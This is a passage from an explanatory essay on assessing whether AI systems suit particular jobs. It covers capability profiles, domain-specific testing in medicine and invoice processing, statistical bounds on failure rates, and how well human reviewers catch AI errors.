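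Next, they used the right and wrong answers of six Google and OpenAI systems to estimate each system's abilities. Ability levels and demands share one scale, so a system with a level of 3 that faces a demand of 2 has a *margin* of +1. The overall height of a profile is meaningful only relative to the other systems in the same analysis.

| Dimension | Average level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
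|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (past events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (how actions and objects bring about results) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (things still exist and matter when out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

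The six profiles had much the same shape, with facts, social cognition and language at the top and object permanence at the bottom. The systems differed most clearly in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37.

The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that need factual memory and 57% of those that need planning, but their levels are 5.59 for factual memory and 1.99 for planning. Most questions need several abilities at once, so when a system fails, the statistical model has to estimate which one was missing. If that estimate is poor, the profile will be wrong even if every answer was marked correctly.

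To check that step, Prunty and colleagues simulated answers from 20 invented systems with known abilities, then tried to recover those abilities from the answers. The correlation between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across dimensions. These results are good, but the same model produced and analysed the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise shows the method is consistent with itself, but not whether real tasks fit the model's assumptions.

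Another weakness of the check affects the main findings. The artificial systems' levels all lay between 1.08 and 4.60, but five of the six real systems scored above 5.7 for factual memory, and five scored below 0.3 for object permanence. The most striking peak and valley are therefore both outside the tested range. The questions don't reach the peak either, since none demands level 5 on any dimension. The order of the dimensions may well be right, but I wouldn't put much weight on the distances between them.

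The other half of the comparison came from a survey of employees in six broad areas of work, from warehousing to client care, which yielded 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching or managing people. For each activity, they picked the five abilities an imaginary robot helper would need most and divided 100 points among them. The average points became the weights. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do practised tasks) received the most points for nearly every activity.

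The *suitability score* combines the weights *w* with the ability levels *c*:

*S* = (Σ*wθᵖ*)^(1/*p*), where *θ* = *eᶜ*

The setting *p* controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At the default, *p* = 0, the formula becomes a geometric mean, and the logarithm of *S* is the weighted average of the ability levels, Σ*wc*.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. A buyer could have picked the same two from the unweighted percentage of correct answers (73.3% and 68.4%), since no other model scored above 62%. This is expected given the strong general factor in benchmark scores. Employees in every kind of work asked for much the same abilities, so the weights were unlikely to change the order.

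The scores are more useful for deciding where to use AI than for choosing which system to buy. Averaged over the six systems, log *S* was highest for administration (3.47) and research (3.31), and among the lowest for long-term planning (2.50). Prunty and colleagues also ran the analysis for one company with 35 usable responses. They found that communicating and researching were the company's clearest opportunities for using AI. Problem solving and computer use mattered just as much to the staff, but the systems were less suited to those tasks.

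### When strengths compensate and when they don't

A task can require several abilities, and a system may be strong in one and weak in another. Sometimes the strength makes up for the weakness, as when a person who forgets to do things gets by with careful planning. In other tasks, the weakest ability is a bottleneck. For example, someone with excellent spatial awareness still can't drive a car without having learned how to operate it. Both examples come from Prunty and colleagues, whose statistical model can represent either case.

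Suppose a task needs three abilities, and the system's margins are +3, +3 and −1. The model combines the margins into one number, *z*, and predicts success with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), if its intercept (a constant added to *z*) is zero. Averaging the margins treats the abilities as fully compensating. The weakest-link rule uses only the lowest margin. Between them is a *soft minimum*, which leans towards the lowest margin without ignoring the others:

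*z* = −(1/*τ*) ln[(1/*K*) Σ*e*^(−*τm*)]

*m* stands for each margin, *K* is the number of abilities the task needs, and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. As *τ* approaches 0, the rule becomes averaging, and as *τ* grows, it approaches the weakest link.

| Rule | Combined margin *z* | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | +1.67 | 84% |
| Soft minimum, *τ* = 1 | +0.06 | 52% |
| Weakest link | −1.00 | 27% |

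The forecast for the same system and task ranges from fairly reliable performance to failure most of the time, depending on an assumption that no benchmark score contains.

Averaging suits work where one ability can stand in for another, or where a colleague will supply what is missing. An analyst who asks for background on a market can use a well-informed but badly organised answer. The weakest-link rule suits work that is useless or dangerous unless every part is right. A prescription needs the right drug, the right dose and no clash with the patient's other medicines, and deep knowledge of pharmacology doesn't make up for a misplaced decimal point in the dose. Much office work is somewhere in between. A tactful reply to a customer may still be acceptable if the system slightly misread the question, but not if it misread the question completely.

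When errors have serious consequences and nobody has shown that a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses, it is safer to assume that the system will perform a task only as well as its weakest required ability allows. A firm that assumes this will reject some uses that would have worked. The assumption also considers only the abilities needed for a single task, so it can miss failures in a chain of steps, where small errors can accumulate even when no ability is weak.

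Prunty and colleagues used the soft minimum with *τ* = 1 to estimate their profiles. They tried five temperatures on the artificial systems and chose the one that best recovered the ability that was hardest to recover. That is a reasonable way to get stable estimates, but it isn't evidence about how jobs behave. The soft minimum also raises predicted success when a task has extra requirements that the system meets easily, which shouldn't happen with a true bottleneck. If the task above needed seven abilities with margins of +3 instead of two, predicted success would rise from 52% to 72%, although the weakness would be just as serious.

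The default suitability score penalizes a weak ability even less, because it averages the ability levels. If three abilities have equal weight, a system with levels of 6, 6 and 0 gets the same log *S* as one with 4, 4 and 4. Setting *p* to −1 lowers the uneven system's log *S* to about 1.1, while setting it to 1 raises it to 5.6. The even system stays at 4 in both cases. The researchers varied *p* from −2 to 2 and found that the top system stayed the same for 17 of the 18 activities. This gives some assurance to someone choosing among those six systems, one of which was ahead on most of the abilities that employees valued, but little to someone choosing between an uneven system and an even one, or deciding whether to use any of them.

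### What the score leaves out

The score has no pass mark because the employees rated how important each ability is to an activity, not how much of it the activity demands. Planning might get 40 points out of 100 both for arranging the office cleaning rota and for scheduling a hospital's operating theatres. If the other weights matched too, a system would get the same score for both, even if it could manage only the rota. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and present the score as a way to decide which uses deserve a pilot, much as an aptitude test can shortlist job applicants without replacing the probationary period.

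An activity can get a high suitability score even if the system can't do it. The survey defines "tool use" as working with physical tools or machines, or moving and altering objects by hand. The six systems have no hands and took mostly text-based tests. Yet with the weights from employees in customer service, marketing and human resources, tool use got the highest suitability score of any activity, 3.76. Probably few of these employees picked it, which would make the weights unreliable. But more respondents wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because the formula doesn't account for whether the system can do the activity at all.

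The survey weights have a bias that matters particularly for systems with uneven capabilities. Employees seldom picked object permanence or spatial reasoning, and the researchers suspect that people overlook abilities they use without thinking. Employers have never had to check, for example, that a new clerk knows a file still exists after the drawer is closed. Object permanence was also the systems' weakest dimension, so the survey may give the least weight to the weaknesses that would surprise an employer most. A firm can reduce this risk by asking which mistakes no competent employee would make and testing for those directly.

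The researchers would like to replace the importance weights with ratings of how much each workplace task demands, on the same 0-to-5 scale as the test questions. The firm could then use the score to forecast success and check the forecast against results. They didn't do this because few firms have a collection of real tasks to rate, and asking employees to rate every task would take too long. Even such ratings would describe what a task demands of a person. A human programmer relies on planning and practised skill, but an AI system may write the same program in a different way.

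The profiles also describe models on their own, whereas firms usually buy a model with surrounding software. A program that keeps track of open files can make up for poor object permanence, and a well-designed set of tools reduces the need to work out what actions are possible. Adding such software may be cheaper than waiting for a better model for some weaknesses. But the tests contain little long-term planning, few images and little interactive use of tools, so a system could have weaknesses in these areas that its profile doesn't show.

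Part of a job's difficulty comes from the organisation around it. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty, which depends on how a firm divides its work, who has to coordinate with whom, what rules govern decisions and how the firm judges results. The paper finds that existing benchmarks cover these conditions only partly and unevenly. A system might fill in every tax form correctly and still fail in the role because it doesn't know that the finance director has to approve any refund claim above a certain amount. A table of error rates or a list of eight abilities would reveal that problem only if the test included the approval rule.

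## Testing a system in the domain where it will work

The import firm could check whether a system follows the finance director's approval rule by giving it the firm's own refund claims. This is *domain-specific testing*, which uses cases from the field and setting where the system will work. The best examples come from medicine, where researchers have run some careful tests of this kind and counted how rare they are.

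Nearly half of more than 500 clinical AI studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Index took these figures from another report, and *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) traces them to a 2025 JAMA review by Bedi and colleagues, which covered studies up to February 2024. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers the period up to September 2025 and found 4,609 studies. About 23% used real patient data, 37% set exam-style tasks and 40% used simulated scenarios. The two reviews may define real data differently, so the rise from 5% to 23% may not all be progress. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the system and then track the results.

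Systems can rank differently on an exam than on more realistic work. TechTarget describes a comparison of general-purpose models with specialist medical tools on 500 licensing-exam questions, 500 items from HealthBench (a set of realistic medical conversations) and 100 real queries from doctors. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini came first on the exam with 97.4%, but OpenAI's GPT led on the conversations, by 88.0% to Gemini's 79.3%. OpenEvidence, a specialist tool, trailed the leader by 8 points on the exam and 25 on the conversations. OpenAI built HealthBench, which may have helped its own model, so a hospital would still need to run its own test.

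### Designing the test

A test starts with a written description of the role. Suppose a hospital wants a system to draft replies to patients' messages. The description would cover which kinds of message the system will answer, which it must pass to a person, what records it can see and who checks the drafts. The test should also include messages the system must pass on. If it is supposed to pass on any message that mentions chest pain, drafting a reply counts as a failure, even if the advice is sensible.

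Next, the hospital draws a random sample of recent messages, because staff who choose "typical" cases by hand will tend to choose tidy ones. The sample keeps the messages' spelling mistakes and missing details. Their wording matters as well as their medical content. BRIDGE, a benchmark built from health records, case reports and consultations, attributes a drop in models' performance to the nuanced language of health care, Medical Economics (2026) reports.

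In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) approximated real cases by asking 145 Kenyan nurses to write 7,606 scenarios based on their work. Local doctors then removed scenarios that were incomplete, non-clinical or otherwise unsuitable. The researchers also removed some poor answers by the doctors, which left 5,107 scenarios. Dropping incomplete scenarios makes grading easier, but it also removes cases where the right response is to ask for more information.

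Leaving follow-up questions out of a test is a serious omission, because models can be weak at asking them. Researchers at Dartmouth trained six language models on more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, then had them draft replies to real messages. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports that the drafts were often warmer than the clinicians' own, and that the models were fairly good at scheduling and repeat prescriptions. But where a clinician would ask when the pain started, the models tended to go straight to a diagnosis and a treatment.

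A random sample will contain few emergencies, so the hospital should add rare and high-stakes cases from its archives and incident reports. Mwaniki and colleagues similarly drew up to 46 scenarios from each of twelve categories, so that newborn care counted as much as adult health. The hospital must keep the results for the added cases separate, or weight them by the task mix, because the enlarged sample no longer resembles an ordinary week.

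Before anyone sees the output, experts should list what an acceptable answer must contain. The Index cites NOHARM, a benchmark on which leading models made 11.8 to 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases. About 77% of these were omissions, such as not recommending a critical test. A grader without a list can easily pass a fluent reply that is missing one sentence.

The graders shouldn't know who or what wrote each answer. In the Kenyan test, six family doctors graded blind, in pairs. They discussed scores that differed by more than one point and kept the lower score when the difference was one point. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, found that 24 lacked blinding and that most asked each question only once, which can hide how much a model's answers vary. If a hospital uses an AI model as the grader, Carro and colleagues advise choosing one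 from a different family to the model being tested, because models tend to favour their own output.

The hospital also needs to know how well its staff do the same work under their usual conditions. The Index reports that a Microsoft system diagnosed 85.5% of difficult published cases correctly, against about 20% for doctors, but the doctors worked without their usual tools. In the Kenyan test, graders gave the doctors 2.86 out of 5 for following guidelines and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. More than half of the 51 doctors had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop. Junior doctors do much of this work in Kenya, so the comparison is relevant there, but it would mislead a hospital whose messages go to senior specialists.

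Finally, the hospital should break the results down by task type, since an average over messages like Dartmouth's would combine repeat prescriptions with undiagnosed pain.

### How many cases are enough

Many tests are too small to show that serious failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

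(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean cases, a hospital can say that the failure rate is below 1%. To say that it is below 0.1%, it needs 3,000. The sample sizes in the Kenyan test show what even a perfect score would have established:

| Cases, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
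|---|---|
| 18 (palliative care) | 15% |
| 29 (critical care) | 10% |
| 46 (each of the other ten categories) | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 507 (the whole sample) | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Chen and colleagues found that at least a quarter of clinical studies had samples smaller than 30. A study that small can't rule out a failure rate of about 10%, even if it finds no failures, so it is a poor basis for approving a system. It can still be a quick way to reject a bad one. If a system fails on 12% of cases, a test of 30 cases will reveal at least one failure about 98% of the time.

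One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would then need roughly 475 cases to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Requiring no failures in 300 cases will also reject many systems that meet this standard. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, for example, has only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few failures would be fairer.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose the import firm tests 300 invoices, ten from each of 30 suppliers. If the system misreads one supplier's layout, it will probably misread all ten. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

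*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 invoices are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to more than 5%. Running the same invoice ten times doesn't help either. It shows how consistent the system is on that invoice, but it adds no new invoices.

### Why one pooled result is unsafe

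These numbers apply to one task type. A hospital with twelve types of message needs 3,600 cases in total without a failure to support "below 1%" for each type, and 36,000 for "below 0.1%". But if the true failure rate were 1% for all twelve types, each would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one did would be 46%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 550 cases per type, or 6,600 in all.

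Pooling the types and stopping at 300 messages can hide a high failure rate in a rare but dangerous type. Suppose that 1% of messages describe a possible stroke, and the system mishandles half of these but gets everything else right. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 300 messages will contain about three describing a possible stroke, and 22% of the time it will show no failures. The hospital would then conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, which is true of all messages together, but the rate is 50% for the patients with the most at stake.

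Pooling the results would be safer with a nurse, because a nurse who handles 297 routine messages well will probably also recognise a stroke. When a system's capabilities are uneven, its success on routine messages is much weaker evidence of how it will handle the other three.

No hospital will grade 36,000 messages before it starts using the system. It can merge task types, but only if it has evidence that the system fails on them at similar rates. It can also spend most of its testing budget on the types where an error does the most damage. Often the cheapest option is to not use the system for any task type the hospital can't afford to test.

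### What happens to patients

An AI system's good answers in tests don't guarantee that patients will get better. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu, has tested AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In an early study in the clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025).

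A randomised trial followed, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and asked whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms had not cleared up.

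Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics; one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, the failure rate was no lower in the AI group, so the trial provides little evidence that the tool benefits patients, though it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

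The trial was too small to detect a meaningful difference because failures were rare. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting one would take about 139,000 people. A standard approximation is that each group needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* when the failure rate is near *p*. If *p* is 2% and the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each group needs about 12,500 people. If it prevents two per 1,000, each group needs about 78,000. The 3/*n* rule needs a much smaller sample because it only has to show that failures are rare, while a trial has to separate the tool's effect from failures that would have happened anyway.

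Agweyu and colleagues could measure the quality of care with far fewer cases. An expert panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A firm testing its own system will usually have to rely on measures like these. Such measures are close to what the system does, so errors are common enough to be counted, but the firm must assume that better advice leads to better results.

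The trial also showed a possible weakness in the tool, since clinicians without it were more likely to identify patients at risk of type 2 diabetes. This may be chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. But a hospital considering a similar tool should test diabetes screening separately, because a small decline there would barely affect the overall quality score.

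### When the most capable configuration does worst

Domain tests can also overturn a choice based on a system's reputation. Rui Yang Teo describes a case in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026). Teo and a co-author at MIT built a team of AI agents to resolve errors in supplier invoices for a company that handles more than $75 billion of them a year. The study is probably a master's project, since MIT's student profile *Rui Yang Teo* describes one on the same subject at a Fortune 100 healthcare company.

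Four configurations processed the same 44 test invoices. The most expensive, which combined the strongest available reasoning model with a premium model for reading documents, resolved 91% without human help. A budget configuration resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44. Every failure came from one task, spotting duplicate invoices, which required the system to weigh five competing rules. Teo thinks the strongest model did worse because it deliberated too much and hedged on borderline matches that a simpler one just flagged.

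The gap between the best and worst configurations is four invoices. If the two were equally good and disagreed on four invoices, all four disagreements would favour the same one about one time in eight. The perfect score is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6.6%. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and doesn't present the results as a final ranking. The results do show that a buyer can't assume the most capable model will do best on a particular job.

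The company should also consider how much harm each failure would do. If the strongest model hedged by sending an invoice to a clerk, it wasted a few minutes. If a more decisive model wrongly cleared a duplicate, the company would pay the same bill twice. A configuration that resolves fewer invoices could therefore be the better choice if its errors do less harm. The 44 invoices contained clearly defined errors, so the results don't show how the configurations would handle the ambiguous cases that people find hardest.

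Two other results support testing the whole system together. When the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but switched to a cheaper document reader, computation per invoice rose by about 68%, because the agent first had to clean up messier text. Adding a supervisor that could send work back for another attempt slowed the system and did not change which cases it resolved.

### What makes a result invalid

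A test loses its value if the system has already seen the answers. A firm's private records are safer than a public benchmark, but its engineers can still fit the system to the test cases by rewriting the system's instructions until it passes them. The score then no longer predicts performance on new cases, so the firm should keep a second set that nobody uses for tuning. If it trains a model on past messages, as the Dartmouth researchers did, it should test on messages from different patients and, ideally, from a later period.

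Small changes to the inputs can also invalidate a result. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. The researchers thought the questions still required the same clinical reasoning, although the new format may be somewhat harder because a candidate can't look for a familiar answer. Either way, a high score on the original questions was poor evidence of how the models would do on slightly different ones. A firm can check for this by rewording some cases, reordering their details and adding irrelevant ones.

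Tasks described in the same words can differ between settings. At the company Teo studied, one regional division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention and another only 67%. The obstacles include inconsistent tax treatment and suppliers with several bank accounts. A test on the first division's invoices would provide little information about performance in the second, so the company would need a sample from each.

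Model updates are harder to avoid. The Kenyan trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to WEMU, and its results appeared almost a year after the last patient enrolled. Handler notes that newer models have replaced many of those in the published studies. A hospital can still learn from published trials how to fit a tool into a clinic, but those trials will rarely cover the version it is about to buy.

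Medical regulators have begun to plan for updates. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets it make successive updates after the first authorisation. According to the Index, about 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 used one.

Any organisation can do something similar by deciding in advance which changes will trigger a retest. These should include new instructions, tools and document readers as well as new model versions. If the provider allows it, the organisation should keep using the same model version until it has tested the update.

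An efficient retest runs the old and new versions on the same cases and looks at which results changed. If the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 18, the new version may have fixed 12 errors and introduced 10. If all 10 new errors concern drug doses, the hospital should keep the old version for those messages or send them to a pharmacist. If the new version instead correctly answers all of 300 dose questions that the old version got right, the hospital can say, by the 3/*n* rule, that the update introduced errors on fewer than 1% of such questions.

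The hospital should add fresh cases at each retest, because old ones can leak into training data and patients' needs change. Generating the answers costs little; Mwaniki and colleagues paid less than $9 per model for all 507 scenarios. The main expense is the experts' time. If two doctors each spend five minutes on every answer, grading 3,600 cases takes 600 hours, which few hospitals could manage with every update. The hospital can reserve the full test for the task types where errors do the most harm, and check the rest with smaller samples and closer human review.

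## Human review as the safeguard in a limited role

Closer human review can make up for lighter testing only if the reviewers find the mistakes. The *catch rate* is the share of a system's errors that a reviewer or an automatic check detects before they take effect. If a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, then

remaining error = *e* × (1 − *c*)

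Suppose a system gets 5% of its ordinary cases wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors. In one area where it is weak, the system gets 30% of cases wrong, and the reviewer catches only 30% of those errors.

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Valley, if the catch rate held up | 30% | 60% | 12% |
| Valley, with the lower catch rate | 30% | 30% | 21% |

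The error rate is six times as high in the valley as on ordinary work, but the rate of errors left after human review is more than ten times as high. If a tenth of the cases fall in the valley, 3.9% of all cases go out wrong, and more than half of those are from the valley. A manager who measured the reviewers' catch rate on ordinary work and applied it to all cases would expect 3%.

These catch rates are invented, and the real rate in a valley isn't always low. Some valleys are in tasks that people find easy, so a reviewer who looks will see the mistake at once. For example, if an AI system advises someone to walk to a repair shop to get their car fixed, a reviewer needs no expertise to see that they have to bring the car. But reviewers tend to look for the mistakes that people make. An accountant checking a tax form will go over the sums and may never check whether the figures belong to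 the right client. People also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education.

A firm can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by mixing known errors into the system's output and counting how many the reviewers find. It should remove the missed errors before they do harm, and measure the rate separately for each task type. If reviewers find 18 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

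Reviewers can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If they do this to a share *s* of the right answers, the formula becomes

remaining error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Review then reduces errors only if *s* is less than *ec*/(1 − *e*). With a 5% error rate (*e*) and a 60% catch rate (*c*), *s* must be below about 3.2%.

Reviewers can easily exceed such a limit. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If every override of right advice produced an error and every override of wrong advice fixed one, participants were wrong in 36% of trials, compared with 25% if they had accepted all the advice. They overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice with one version of the display and 35.4% with another. Under the same assumption, the second version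 led to fewer errors overall (33% against 38%) because participants also overrode less of the right advice.

### Competent people who miss errors

The 2023 experiment that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" is also evidence about human review. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in prompting. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's ability, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

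The researchers chose another task to be beyond the AI's ability. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of those working without AI got it right. The share was 19 percentage points lower among those using AI, and lowest among those who had taken the prompting course.

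GPT-4 is long out of date, and one task chosen because the model would get it wrong can't show how often such tasks come up at work. The result still matters for anyone who relies on human review. Most of these consultants could evidently have solved the problem themselves, so a reviewer's own skill at a task is a poor guide to how often they will catch the AI's mistakes on it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing one with citations from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and textbooks. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

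That figure overstates the catch rate because it leaves out the questions that both CORA and the physicians got wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%.

Citations made a large difference, though the samples were small. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Mistakes in a valley would be particularly hard for reviewers to catch if the system produced plausible sources for them.

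Reviewers can also judge a case correctly and still follow the AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. Among those who classified the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% still changed the patient's management to follow it. Reviewers may also stop admitting doubt. Across five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to mostly wrong AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. This is a problem for any firm that expects unsure reviewers to pass a case to someone more senior.

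Some reviewers do much better. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 120 wrong AI predictions in 5,264 readings, but only 12 readings met its definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This may be partly because pathologists can check a prediction against the slide. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Their oversight exposed most hallucinations, and the cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall.

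Reviewers can be more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting, and the higher correction rate didn't make up for them, so final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%).

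### What reduces over-reliance

Training reviewers isn't enough to keep AI errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had up to six cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half the cases had flawed recommendations, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

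Showing how far to trust each answer looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians faced a similar test with a newer model. Half of them also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The rating also depends on the other models detecting the mistake, so the light could well be green for a wrong answer on a task where all current models are weak.

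Reviewers could also commit to an answer before they see the system's, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but were more susceptible when its output came early and with little help in interpreting it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it after giving their own scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. The group that saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

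Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial mostly measured how well clinicians used good advice. Seeing the system's answer only after giving their own could still help clinicians when the advice is bad, but the system's answer may not be independent of theirs. The clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, and the transcripts suggested that it drew on them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A firm that wants two independent opinions should keep the reviewer's answer from the system as well.

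Experience helps reviewers resist AI errors, but how much it helps varies between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had nine readers, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but didn't change the share for very experienced readers.

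In the "I don't know" experiments, paying people for accuracy also made them rely less on AI advice, although they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without AI.

### More output than people can review

Most of these experiments gave reviewers a handful of cases and time to think. At work, a system that speeds up production also gives reviewers more to check. Suppose a reviewer who catches 60% of errors gets twice as many cases and, short of time, approves half of them unread. The catch rate falls to 30%. If 5% of cases contain an error, the share that still contain one after review rises from 2% to 3.5%. Because there are also twice as many cases, 3.5 times as many errors get through.

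Something like this may have happened at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Code changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The total number of changes grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

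The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. People still did more reviewing than before. The figures imply that they commented on roughly two-thirds more changes, while the number without a human comment about quadrupled.

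Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it reveals little about the catch rate. For a defect to end in a revert, it has to get past review, and then someone has to notice it and decide to undo the change. Roughly,

share reverted = *e* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

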